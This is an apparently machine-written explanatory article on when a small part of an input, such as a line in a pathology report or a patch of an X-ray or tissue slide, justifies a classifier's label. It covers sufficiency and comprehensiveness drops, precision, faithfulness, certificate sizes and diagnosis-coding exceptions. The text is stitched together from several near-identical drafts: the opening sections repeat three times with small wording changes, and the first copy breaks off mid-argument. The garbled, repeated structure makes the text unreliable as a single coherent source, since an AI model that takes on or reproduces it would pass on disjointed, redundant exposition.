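# Localised evidence in images and medical records: when a small part of the input is enough to justify a classifier's label

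## What it means for part of an input to justify a label

A classifier is a program that gives an input, such as a document or an image, a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. Most modern classifiers give no reason for the label. One way to supply a reason is to point to a small part of the input and claim that it is enough to justify the label.

A pathologist's report on a tumour may run to several hundred words about the specimen, the stains and the patient's history, with one line that reads "primary site: stomach". If a classifier that sorts reports by the organ where the cancer began labels this one "stomach", that line justifies the label. Similarly, in a chest X-ray labelled "nodule", meaning a small rounded spot in the lung, one patch shows the spot and the rest shows ribs, heart and healthy lung.

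The line and the patch are rationales, parts of an input that someone offers to justify a label. The rest of the input is the complement. A mask records which parts of the input are in the rationale. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) write it as a string with a one for each word in the rationale and a zero for every other word, so swapping the ones and zeros gives the mask for the complement. Researchers also use "mask" as a verb, meaning to hide part of an input from a model. In text, they delete the words or replace them with a placeholder. In an image, they paint over the pixels with black or an average colour.

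A rationale is useful mostly because it saves time. In the cancer-registry reports studied in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the average report has 579 words and the average expert highlight has about 14. A registrar can check 14 words in seconds, but nobody can check a whole record, or a digitised tissue slide with billions of pixels, that fast. A bad rationale can also be useful, because a registrar who sees the line about the patient's mother's cancer highlighted can spot the mistake at once. All of this assumes that the rationale is enough to justify the label, and people mean at least three different things by "enough".

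### Three senses of "enough"

A rationale is sufficient for the model if the model gives the same label, with about the same confidence, when it receives the rationale alone. It is sufficient for the label if nearly every input that contains it truly has that label. The strictest version of this is a certificate, a set of input values that fixes the label whatever the rest of the input contains. A rationale is sufficient for a human checker if someone with the right training can look at it and tell whether the label is correct. Three invented cases show that a rationale can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

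Suppose the doctors at a skin clinic lay a ruler beside any mole that worries them, and an engineer trains a classifier on the clinic's photographs. Given a photograph of a mole with a ruler, the classifier returns "melanoma" with probability 0.88. Given the same photograph with everything but the ruler blacked out, it returns "melanoma" with probability 0.87. The ruler is sufficient for the model to return the label, but it does not guarantee that the label is true, because a harmless mole can also lie next to a ruler. A dermatologist shown only the ruler could not check the diagnosis.

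Suppose a pathology report states that the carcinoma arose in the pylorus. The pylorus is the lower end of the stomach, so this sentence is enough to justify the label "stomach", as any pathologist could confirm. But if the training reports nearly always used the words "stomach" or "gastric", the classifier may give "stomach" a probability of only 0.30 on this sentence alone. Carton and colleagues found a real example in a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to say whether the second sentence contradicts the first. The annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other. These are enough for a person to answer, but the model's confidence fell sharply when it received only those words.

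The third case could be a patch of a tissue slide with a faint pattern in its texture that nearly always accompanies a certain mutation. The classifier gives the right label from the patch alone, and that label is right for nearly every slide with the pattern. The patch therefore passes the first two tests, but no pathologist can see the pattern, so a person who looks at the patch has to take the label on trust.

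The ruler example has the most support from real data. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) lists ruler markings among seven common artefacts in public collections of skin images, along with hair, gel bubbles and ink. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues covered the lesion in every image, in the harshest version with a black square over about 70% of the pixels. They trained and tested a network on what was left. It scored above a benchmark that 157 German dermatologists had set on intact images, although the network and the dermatologists were tested on different images. The experiment shows that the surroundings carry information about the label, but it doesn't isolate the ruler's contribution. It also doesn't show that a network trained on whole images relies on the surroundings, because Bissoto and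 colleagues trained new networks on the covered images.

### Measuring sufficiency for the model

Two subtractions measure how much a model depends on a rationale. Both start from the label that the model gives to the full input, and follow that label's probability as parts of the input disappear:

**sufficiency drop** = p(label | full input) − p(label | rationale alone)

**comprehensiveness drop** = p(label | full input) − p(label | complement alone)

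*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, defines "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" this way. A sufficiency drop of zero means that the rationale alone does as well as the whole input, and a large comprehensiveness drop means that the model relied on the rationale.

Suppose the classifier gives "stomach" a probability of 0.90 on the full pathology report, 0.75 on the line that names the primary site, and 0.85 on the report without that line. The sufficiency drop is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the line alone recovers most of the model's confidence. The comprehensiveness drop is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so removing the line lowers that confidence only slightly.

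I think the 0.05 in this example reflects redundancy, meaning that the rest of the input also supports the label. DeYoung and colleagues would instead read a score this low as a sign that the line played no part in the decision.

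## What it means for part of an input to justify a label

A classifier is a program that assigns a label from a fixed list to an input, such as a document or an image, usually with a probability. Most modern classifiers give no reason for the label. One way to supply a reason is to point to a small part of the input and claim that this part is enough to justify the label.

A pathologist's report on a tumour might run to several hundred words about the specimen, the stains and the patient's history, with one line that reads "primary site: stomach". A classifier that sorts reports by the organ where the cancer began labels this one "stomach", and anyone who wonders why can look at that line. Similarly, in a chest X-ray labelled "nodule", meaning a small rounded spot in the lung, one patch shows the spot and the rest shows ribs, heart and healthy lung.

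The line and the patch are rationales, which are parts of an input that someone offers to justify a label. The rest of the input is the complement. A mask records which parts of the input are in each. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) represents the mask as a string with a one for each word in the rationale and a zero for every other word, so swapping the ones and zeros gives the complement. Researchers also use "mask" as a verb, meaning to hide part of an input from a model. They delete words or replace them with a placeholder, and they paint image pixels black or an average colour.

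A rationale is useful mostly because it saves time. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied cancer-registry reports that average 579 words, in which the average expert highlight is about 14 words. A reader can check 14 words in seconds, but not a whole record or a digitised tissue slide with billions of pixels. A bad rationale can be useful too, because a reader who sees a highlight on the line about the patient's mother's cancer can spot the mistake at once. All of this assumes that the rationale is enough to justify the label, and "enough" can mean at least three things.

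### Three senses of "enough"

A rationale is sufficient for the model if the model gives the same label, with about the same confidence, when it receives the rationale alone. It is sufficient for the label if nearly every input that contains it truly has that label. The strictest version of this is a certificate, a set of input values that fixes the label whatever the rest of the input contains. A rationale is sufficient for a human checker if someone with the right training can tell from it whether the label is correct. Three invented cases show how a rationale can be sufficient in one of these senses but not in another.

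Suppose the doctors at a skin clinic lay a small ruler beside any mole that worries them, and an engineer trains a classifier on the clinic's photographs. Given a photograph of a mole with a ruler, the classifier returns "melanoma" with probability 0.88. When everything but the ruler is blacked out, it returns 0.87. The ruler is sufficient for the model to return the label, but it does not make the label true, because a harmless mole can lie next to a ruler. A dermatologist also could not check the diagnosis from a picture of the ruler alone.

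Suppose a pathology report states that the carcinoma arose in the pylorus, the lower end of the stomach. That sentence establishes the label "stomach", as any pathologist can confirm. But if the training reports nearly always used the words "stomach" or "gastric", the classifier may give "stomach" a probability of only 0.30 on this sentence alone. The sentence is then enough to establish the label and convince a reader, but not to make the model confident. Carton and colleagues found a real case of this in a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other, which is enough for a person to answer. When the model was given only those words, its probability for its original answer fell by 0.998.

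An example of the third case would be a patch of a tissue slide with a faint regularity in its texture that nearly always accompanies a certain mutation. The classifier gives the right label from the patch alone, and the label is right for nearly every slide with that texture. No pathologist can see the regularity, so a person who looks at the patch still has to take the label on trust.

The ruler example reflects real data. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) lists ruler markings among seven common artefacts in public collections of skin images, along with hair, gel bubbles and ink. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (2019), Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues covered the lesion in every image, then trained and tested a network on what remained. In the harshest version, a black square covered about 70% of the pixels. The network scored above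 a benchmark that 157 German dermatologists had set on intact images, although the network and the dermatologists were tested on different sets of pictures. The surroundings therefore carry information about the label. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the ruler, and because the networks trained on covered images, it does not prove that a network trained on whole images relies on the surroundings.

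### Measuring sufficiency for the model

Two subtractions measure how much a model depends on a rationale. Both start from the label that the model gives to the full input, and follow that label's probability as parts of the input disappear:

sufficiency drop = p(label | full input) − p(label | rationale alone)

comprehensiveness drop = p(label | full input) − p(label | complement alone)

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call these quantities "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with rationales marked by people. A sufficiency drop of zero means that the model gives the label the same probability from the rationale alone as from the whole input. A large comprehensiveness drop means that the probability falls sharply when the rationale is removed, so the model needed it.

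Suppose the classifier gives "stomach" a probability of 0.90 on the full pathology report, 0.75 on only the line that names the primary site, and 0.85 on the report without that line. The sufficiency drop is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the line alone is enough to produce most of the original probability. The comprehensiveness drop is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so removing the line lowers the probability only slightly.

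The drop of 0.05 does not show that the line played no part in the decision, although DeYoung and colleagues read a low score that way. A pathology report usually names the organ more than once. The heading may read "gastrectomy", for example, and the microscopic description may mention gastric mucosa. If two passages are each enough to justify the label, cutting out either one changes little, even when the model uses both. Carton and colleagues give an example from a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, in which the annotator marked one insult and missed another. The marked insult alone reproduced the model's answer, and cutting it out lowered the probability by only 0.001. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, allow for this by searching an input for every separate part that would lead the model to the same decision. A small comprehensiveness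 drop means that the rest of the input is also enough for the model, but it does not show which of the two the model used.

Either drop can be negative, meaning that the probability rises. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives an example from a film review. The model rates the review as more likely to be positive when it receives only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when it receives the whole sentence, because the other words lower that probability.

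A drop of 0.15 also has no fixed meaning until one knows what the model does with nothing at all. In the Wikipedia data the model answers "no attack" to an empty input, so for a harmless comment an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each drop with the drop on a blank input:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop on the rationale ÷ drop on a blank input)

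The pathology classifier gives "stomach" 0.90 on the full text and 0.75 on the line alone. If it gives 0.30 on a blank page, the blank drop is 0.60, and the line recovers three quarters of it. If it gives 0.80 on a blank page, because most of its training reports concerned the stomach, the line scores lower than no text at all. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* uses the same correction for the blank-page score.

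## What it means for part of an input to justify a label

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a document or an image, and gives it a label from a fixed list, usually with a probability. Most modern classifiers give no reason for the label. One way to supply a reason is to point to a small part of the input and claim that this part is enough to justify the label.

A pathologist's report on a tumour may contain several hundred words about the specimen, the stains and the patient's history, and one line that reads "primary site: stomach". A classifier that sorts reports by the organ where the cancer began labels this one "stomach", and a reader can see why from that line. Similarly, in a chest X-ray labelled "nodule", meaning a small rounded spot in the lung, one patch of the film shows the spot and the rest shows ribs, heart and healthy lung.

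The line and the patch are rationales, which are parts of an input that someone offers to justify a label. The rest of the input is the complement. A mask records which parts belong to each. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) represents the mask as a string with a one for each word in the rationale and a zero for every other word. Researchers also use "mask" as a verb, meaning to hide part of an input from a model. In text, they delete the words or replace them with a placeholder; in an image, they paint over the pixels with black or an average colour.

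A rationale is useful mostly because it saves the reader time. The cancer-registry reports in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) average 579 words, and the expert highlights average about 14. A reader can check 14 words in seconds, but not a whole record or a digitised tissue slide with billions of pixels. A bad rationale can also be useful, because a reader who sees the highlight on a line about the patient's mother's cancer will spot the mistake at once. These benefits assume that the rationale is enough to justify the label, and "enough" can mean at least three different things.

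### Three senses of "enough"

A rationale is sufficient for the model if the model gives the same label, with about the same confidence, when it receives the rationale alone. It is sufficient for the label if nearly every input that contains it truly has that label. The strictest version of this is a certificate, a set of input values that fixes the label whatever the rest of the input contains. A rationale is enough for a person to check when someone with the right training can look at it and tell whether the label is correct. Three invented cases show how a rationale can meet some of these conditions and fail others.

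Suppose the doctors at a skin clinic lay a ruler beside any mole that worries them, and an engineer trains a classifier on the clinic's photographs. Given a photograph of a mole with a ruler, the classifier returns "melanoma" with probability 0.88. When everything but the ruler is blacked out, the probability is 0.87. The ruler is sufficient for the model, but it does not make the label true, because a harmless mole can also lie next to a ruler. Nor could a dermatologist check the label from a picture of the ruler alone.

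Suppose a pathology report states that the carcinoma arose in the pylorus. The pylorus is the lower end of the stomach, so the sentence is enough to justify the label "stomach", as any pathologist can confirm. But it may not be enough for the classifier. If the training reports nearly always used the words "stomach" or "gastric", the classifier may give "stomach" a probability of only 0.30 on this sentence alone. Carton and colleagues found a real case of this kind in a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The annotator marked "sits" in one sentence and "laying" in the other, which is enough for a person to choose the label. When the model was given only those words, its probability for its original answer fell by 0.998.

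An example of the third case could be a patch of a tissue slide whose texture has a faint regularity that nearly always accompanies a certain mutation. The classifier gives the right label from the patch alone, and that label is right for nearly every slide with the same texture. No pathologist can see the regularity, so a person who looks at the patch still has to take the label on trust.

The ruler example has some basis in real data. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) lists ruler markings among seven common artefacts in public collections of skin images, along with hair, gel bubbles and ink. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) covered the lesion in every image, then trained and tested a network on what remained. In the harshest version, a black square covered about 70% of the pixels, and the network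 still scored above a benchmark set by 157 German dermatologists on intact images, although the network and the dermatologists were tested on different images. So the surroundings carry information about the label. The experiment does not test the ruler separately, and because the networks were trained on covered images, it does not prove that a network trained on whole images relies on the surroundings.

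### Measuring sufficiency for the model

Two subtractions measure how much a model depends on a rationale. Both start from the label that the model gives to the full input, and follow that label's probability as parts of the input disappear:

sufficiency drop = p(label | full input) − p(label | rationale alone)

comprehensiveness drop = p(label | full input) − p(label | complement alone)

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, calls these quantities "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness". If the sufficiency drop is zero, the model does as well with the rationale alone as with the whole input. A large comprehensiveness drop means that the model needed the rationale.

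Suppose the classifier gives "stomach" a probability of 0.90 on the full pathology report, 0.75 on the line that names the primary site, and 0.85 on the report without that line. The sufficiency drop is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the line alone recovers most of the model's confidence. The comprehensiveness drop is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so removing the line lowers the model's confidence only slightly.

The drop of only 0.05 does not show that the line played no part in the decision, although DeYoung and colleagues do read a low score that way. A pathology report usually names the organ more than once: the heading may read "gastrectomy" and the microscopic description may mention gastric mucosa. If either passage is enough to justify the label, cutting out one changes little, even when the model uses both. Carton and colleagues give the example of a Wikipedia comment in which the annotator marked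 one personal attack and missed another. The marked words alone reproduced the model's answer, and cutting them out lowered the probability by only 0.001. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, allow for this by searching an input for a collection of separate parts, each of which would lead the model to the same decision. In the stomach example, the small comprehensiveness drop means that the rest of the report is also nearly enough for the model, but it does not show which passage the model used.

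Either drop can be negative. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) shows a film review that a model rates as more probably positive when it receives only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when it receives the whole sentence.

A drop of 0.15 is also hard to judge until one knows what the model does with no input at all. In the Wikipedia data the model answers "no attack" to an empty text, so for a harmless comment an empty rationale looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each drop with the drop on a blank input, which comes to this:

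normalised sufficiency = 1 − (drop on the rationale ÷ drop on a blank input)

If the pathology classifier gives "stomach" a score of 0.30 on a blank page, the blank drop is 0.60, and the line recovers three quarters of what the full text adds. If it gives "stomach" 0.80 on a blank page because most of its training reports concerned the stomach, the line scores lower than a blank page. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) also measures sufficiency against a blank input.

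Some published sufficiency scores use the opposite scale, where higher is better. Carton and colleagues, and later Metzner and colleagues, report sufficiency as 1 minus the drop, with negative drops set to zero, so the line in the pathology report scores 0.85 on their scale. From here on, "sufficiency drop" means the plain difference, for which lower is better and the line scores 0.15.

Even with the scale settled, the sufficiency score depends on the model at least as much as on the rationale. Carton and colleagues scored the same human highlights with several models. In five of six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a large language model and the most accurate of the set, than for logistic regression or random forests. This may be partly because a few words without their surrounding sentences are unlike anything in the training data. Kamp and colleagues warn that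 such fragments can make a model behave erratically. When that happens, a large drop may occur because the input is unusual, not because it lacks evidence.

### Measuring sufficiency for the label

Neither drop involves the truth. A model that is wrong about a report can have a sufficiency drop of zero on the line that misled it. Sufficiency for the label needs a different quantity, the precision of a feature:

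precision of z for a label = P(x truly has the label | x contains z)

Here z is the feature, for instance a phrase or a patch, and x is an input drawn at random from some population. This definition of precision follows *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) describes precision as the probability that an input with the feature has the same label as another randomly drawn input with that feature. If 1,000 reports contain the line "primary site: stomach" and 990 of those cancers began in the stomach, the precision is 0.99. With two classes, a precision of 0.5 leaves one bit of uncertainty about the class, as much as a coin toss, while 0.90 leaves about 0.47 bits and 0.99 about 0.08.

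The precision of a piece of evidence depends heavily on the population. In the clinic where doctors lay rulers only beside worrying moles, 360 of 400 photographs with a ruler might show melanoma, a precision of 0.90. In a clinic that measures every mole, the ruler's precision falls to the share of melanomas among all moles, perhaps 0.05. The line about the stomach should be more reliable across clinics, since its meaning does not depend on one clinic's habits.

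Precision is also harder to measure than the two drops, which need only three runs of the model. No two photographs share a patch pixel for pixel, so estimating a patch's precision requires grouping patches that are alike in some respect, and the result depends on the grouping. The word also has a second use. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which explains single predictions by short rules, defines precision as the share of rule-satisfying inputs to which *the model* gives the same label. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) shows that this is a form of sufficiency for the model, averaged over other inputs. The ruler could score 1.0 under this definition. From here on, precision always refers to the true label.

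### Faithful and plausible

A rationale is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt it. Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since someone who already knew how the model worked would not need one.

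Researchers usually test plausibility by comparing a rationale with the words that people marked, and faithfulness by masking words and measuring how the model's probabilities change. The two tests can favour different methods. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues ranked words by attention, the weights with which a network combines its inputs, and by LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the responses. Attention agreed better with the human marks (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but masking the words that LIME ranked highly reduced the model's probability for its label more (a comprehensiveness drop of 0.187 against 0.129).

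An implausible highlight can also be unfaithful. *CAMEO* (2026) reports that GradCAM++, a method that draws a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction, consistently highlights the ruler in one collection of skin images, and attributes this to the method's strong response to sharp edges. If so, the heat map alone cannot establish that the classifier used the ruler. Some models are designed to avoid this problem. A selector picks the rationale, and a predictor receives only that rationale. DeYoung and colleagues consider such models faithful by construction, but Jacovi and Goldberg consider any claim of built-in interpretability unproven until tested.

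A label can be false even when the evidence for it is both faithful and plausible. Suppose a report contains the line "sections of lung show adenocarcinoma", and a classifier labels the cancer's origin "lung" because of it. The line is faithful because the model used it, and plausible because most readers would accept it. But three paragraphs later the pathologist concludes that the tumour had spread from the colon. A reader who saw only the highlighted line could not know that. To see that the label might be wrong, they would need to know the line's precision, which is the share of reports with such a sentence in which the cancer began in the lung.

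## Which labels can be justified by a small part, and which cannot

Whether a small part of an input can justify a label depends on what makes the label true. One patch containing tumour is enough to justify labelling a tissue slide "tumour", but labelling it "tumour-free" requires checking every patch. Mathematicians have measured this difference for Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no values into a yes-or-no answer.

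### Certificates and their sizes

Suppose software cuts a slide into n patches, and a perfect observer marks each one normal or abnormal. A rule then turns the n marks into a positive or negative label. Here a certificate is a set of patches whose marks fix the label, whatever the other patches contain. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002), in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*, define the size of a certificate as the number of values in it, which here is the number of patches. The smallest certificate for a slide contains the fewest patches that can prove its label.

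Under the rule "positive if any patch is abnormal", one abnormal patch is enough to justify a positive label, but justifying a negative label takes all n patches, because any patch left out could be abnormal.

If a classifier labels an image of n patches positive when at least k are abnormal, and negative otherwise, then k abnormal patches certify a positive label. Certifying a negative label takes n − k + 1 normal patches, because fewer than k patches then remain.

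Under the majority rule, "positive if more than half the patches are abnormal", justifying a label takes just over half the patches for a positive and half for a negative.

Parity is the rule "positive if the number of abnormal patches is odd". Switching any one patch between normal and abnormal changes the label, so every certificate contains all n patches. No disease follows this rule, but it is the extreme case in which only the whole input can justify the label.

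For a slide of 1,000 patches, the smallest certificates have these sizes:

| Rule for a positive label | To certify a positive | To certify a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Any patch abnormal | 1 | 1,000 |
| At least 3 abnormal | 3 | 998 |
| More than half abnormal | 501 | 500 |
| Odd number abnormal | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When a few abnormal patches are enough for a positive label, a small part of the image can justify a positive but not a negative. *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026) discusses an intermediate rule, which divides the input into blocks and returns a positive if every block contains at least one positive value. "Disease in both lungs" is a medical label of this form. If each lung has 500 patches, one abnormal patch from each lung certifies a positive, though neither patch is enough alone. Certifying a negative takes all 500 patches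 of one clear lung.

The "any patch abnormal" rule is also the standard assumption in multiple-instance learning, where a model trains on bags of items, such as the tiles of a slide, and only the bags have labels. The rule treats a bag as positive if it contains at least one positive item, and negative otherwise. This suits a search for cancer in a lymph node, where one small cluster of tumour cells is enough for a positive label. Anyone who trains a model on this assumption takes for granted that every positive slide has a single tile that justifies its label. Whether that is true depends on the disease, and good accuracy in training doesn't prove it.

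### The cost of showing absence

So far we have assumed that the observer makes no mistakes, but real detectors raise false alarms, and under the "any patch abnormal" rule one false alarm is enough to make a healthy slide positive. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of normal patches, and its errors on different patches are independent. The chance that it flags nothing on a slide of 1,000 normal patches is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of such slides would have at least one false alarm. To bring that down to 5%, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal patch in 20,000.

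Suppose 100 slides in a set of 1,000 contain tumour, and the detector flags all of them along with about 569 of the 900 healthy slides. Only 100 of the 669 flagged slides then contain tumour, a precision of about 0.15. A flagged patch is therefore weak evidence of tumour, although a patch that truly shows tumour would be enough to justify the label.

The independence assumption may overstate the problem, because a fold in the tissue or a badly stained corner can cause false alarms in many neighbouring patches at once. If false alarms come in clusters of five, the same average of one false alarm per slide would affect only about 18% of healthy slides.

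A pathologist can correct a false alarm quickly by looking at the flagged patch. A missed tumour is much harder to correct, because if the detector flags nothing, the pathologist has to search all 1,000 patches to discover the mistake, which is the work the detector was supposed to save.

### Where one small part of an image is not enough

A normal chest film is the simplest medical example of a label that depends on absence, because no single patch of the film can show that both lungs are clear. In a written report, the words "normal chest" can be enough to justify the label, but the reader is then relying on a radiologist's examination of the whole film.

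Labels that depend on a count need several pieces of evidence. Pathologists grade breast tumours partly by counting dividing cells in a fixed area of tissue. Suppose a grade requires at least ten. A picture of one dividing cell proves very little, since lower grades have dividing cells too, but ten small pictures, each of a different dividing cell, prove that there are at least ten. Proving that there are only nine requires showing nearly the whole area.

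When a label depends on a ratio, the evidence can be small and still not fit in one patch. Radiologists often call a heart enlarged when it is wider than half the chest. A heart 15 cm wide is enlarged in a chest 28 cm wide, where the ratio is 0.54, but not in a chest 32 cm wide, where it is 0.47. A patch that contains the whole heart is therefore not enough to justify the label. Four points can be almost enough, two at the edges of the heart and two at the inner edges of the ribs, but they lie across the full width of the film. The reader also needs to see the rest of the rib cage to know that the chest isn't wider somewhere else.

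Some labels describe a change since an earlier scan. A lung nodule that measures 8 mm today is growing if it measured 4 mm last year, and stable if it measured 8 mm. The evidence for "growing nodule" is one patch from each scan. If a classifier receives only today's scan, even the entire scan cannot justify the label, and any patch the classifier highlights can show only that a nodule exists.

In diffuse disease, the evidence may be everywhere but too weak to see in any one place. Early emphysema, for example, can make the lung slightly less dense throughout. Suppose the disease shifts the average density of each patch by one fifth of the normal variation between patches, and that patches vary independently. If half of all patients have the disease, the best possible guess from one patch is right about 54% of the time. With 100 patches it is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,000 patches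 about 99.9%. If a disease instead changes the texture plainly wherever it occurs, almost any affected patch is enough to justify the label.

### Exceptions stated elsewhere in the record

In a written record, one sentence can cancel another. Farkas and Szarvas (2008), in *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems*, built programs to assign diagnosis codes to radiology reports. ICD-9-CM was the list of codes that American hospitals used for billing until 2015. The guidelines for radiology reports contained three exceptions:

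- Coders should never code an uncertain diagnosis.
- They should leave out a symptom when the report contains a diagnosis that explains it.
- They should leave out past illnesses that have no direct bearing on the current examination, or give them a different code.

A report that mentions a cough should not get the cough code if it also diagnoses pneumonia. Proving that the code belongs therefore requires showing the word "cough" and every other passage where pneumonia might appear, which means nearly the whole report. A single definite diagnosis of pneumonia is enough to prove that the code does not belong. This is the reverse of the tumour slide, where presence is easier to prove than absence.

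Codes for diseases can have exceptions too. The coding guide gave one code to atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, but excluded congenital, primary and tuberculous forms. Farkas and Szarvas turned each entry of this kind into a rule that adds the code if the document contains at least one of the listed terms and none of the exclusions. Confirming that no exclusion appears requires checking the whole document.

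Farkas and Szarvas added four rules by hand to handle these exceptions, such as "delete the code for fever when the code for pneumonia is present". On the test reports, the rules raised the program's F measure, a score that penalises both missed and extra codes, from 83.21% to 84.85%. They also trained a decision tree to predict which symptom codes the program had added wrongly, and the tree recovered all four rules from the data.

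Negation is easier to handle, because the cancelling words usually stand beside the words they cancel. The word "pneumonia" is poor evidence for pneumonia if the sentence reads "no evidence of pneumonia", but a rationale that includes the whole phrase avoids the mistake. Before assigning codes, Farkas and Szarvas deleted the words between a term of negation ("no", "without") or doubt ("probable", "suspect") and the end of the sentence. The performance of their best system fell by 10.66% without the negation filter, by 9.61% without the doubt filter, and by 18.56% with neither.

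The filters also made mistakes. One report read "Right middle and probable right lower lobe pneumonia". The pneumonia in the middle lobe is certain, but the program treated the word "pneumonia" as doubtful because it came after "probable". A reader who saw only "probable right lower lobe pneumonia" would make the same error.

Human coders did not always follow the guidelines. They tended to code an uncertain diagnosis when the report offered nothing more definite, apparently to avoid leaving the report without a code. "Probable pneumonia" could therefore justify a pneumonia code in one report but not in another, depending on what else the report contained. In an extreme case, a report gave no clinical history and only the impression "Normal chest". The coders inferred that it came from a routine chest X-ray and used the code for that, although the report did not mention one.

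Farkas and Szarvas found no consistent treatment of past illnesses in the data, so they ignored the timing of diagnoses. The three annotators also often disagreed. Comparing one annotator's codes with another's gave F measures between 67% and 76% on the test reports. If experts who read the entire report assign different codes, no excerpt can guarantee the code.

### High precision instead of certainty

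Few rationales in medicine are certificates in the strict sense. Even "primary site: stomach" can be wrong if a later addendum corrects it, so high precision is a more realistic aim.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, weaken the definition of a certificate in this way. Let x be the input, f the function that gives its label, and S a set of positions in the input. Keep the values of x in S, fill in every other position at random, and call the result y. S is δ-relevant if

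P(f(y) = f(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ

With δ = 1, S is a certificate. With δ = 0.99, the label may change in at most 1% of the random completions. If f is the rule for the true label, the probability that the label stays the same is the precision of the values in S, for a population in which the random completions are realistic. If f is a trained classifier, this probability measures how sufficient those values are for the model's label.

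Some rules require much less evidence if the label only has to be very likely, not certain. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that each hidden value is equally likely to be yes or no. On that assumption, revealing about 70 abnormal patches out of 1,000 makes an abnormal majority about 99% likely, whereas a certificate requires 501. Parity still requires every patch, because one hidden patch leaves the answer at 50%.

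The result also depends on how common abnormal patches are. If every hidden patch has a 50% chance of being abnormal, then 999 normal patches leave only a 50% chance that the whole slide is normal. If instead one patch in 10,000 is abnormal, independently of the others, a slide of 1,000 patches has a 90% chance of being normal before anyone looks at it, and a 95% chance after someone finds 500 normal patches. Most of that confidence comes from the fact that abnormal patches are rare, rather than from the patches examined. The blank-page comparison for classifiers corrects for a similar effect.

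In the majority example, the 70 abnormal patches are strong evidence only if their positions were picked without knowing what the patches contained. When half of the patches across all slides are abnormal, nearly every slide has far more than 70 abnormal patches, even if most of its patches are normal. Someone who can search the slide first can therefore almost always find 70 to show, and the precision of this evidence drops from 0.99 to about 0.5. The selector in a rationale model does search first, which is why *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* derives its bound on precision for features that a selector has picked.

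### Many certificates, and the difficulty of finding the smallest

An input usually has more than one certificate. If 40 patches of a slide show tumour, each one certifies "tumour" under the "any patch abnormal" rule. If the label requires three abnormal patches, any three of the 40 form a certificate, which gives 9,880 certificates. A pathologist and a model can therefore highlight completely different patches and both be right.

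Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, study certificates that would no longer be sufficient if any part were removed. They call these prime-implicant explanations, and *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) lists "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" as other names. These certificates justify the classifier's answer, which may differ from the true label.

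Their example is a small classifier that decides whether to admit a student. It uses four facts: whether the student has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. A student with all four is admitted, and there are three minimal explanations for this:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam
- a first application, a passed exam and good grades

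Each of the three lists guarantees admission, but would no longer do so if any item were removed. A minimal list is therefore not always the smallest, since two of these lists have three items and the other has two.

Shih and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. Its decision for one Republican had 30 minimal explanations, and the two shortest contained nine votes each, more than half of the input. No decision the classifier could make had a minimal explanation with fewer than nine votes. Many votes each contribute a little to the label, as in the majority rule, so a few votes can't guarantee it.

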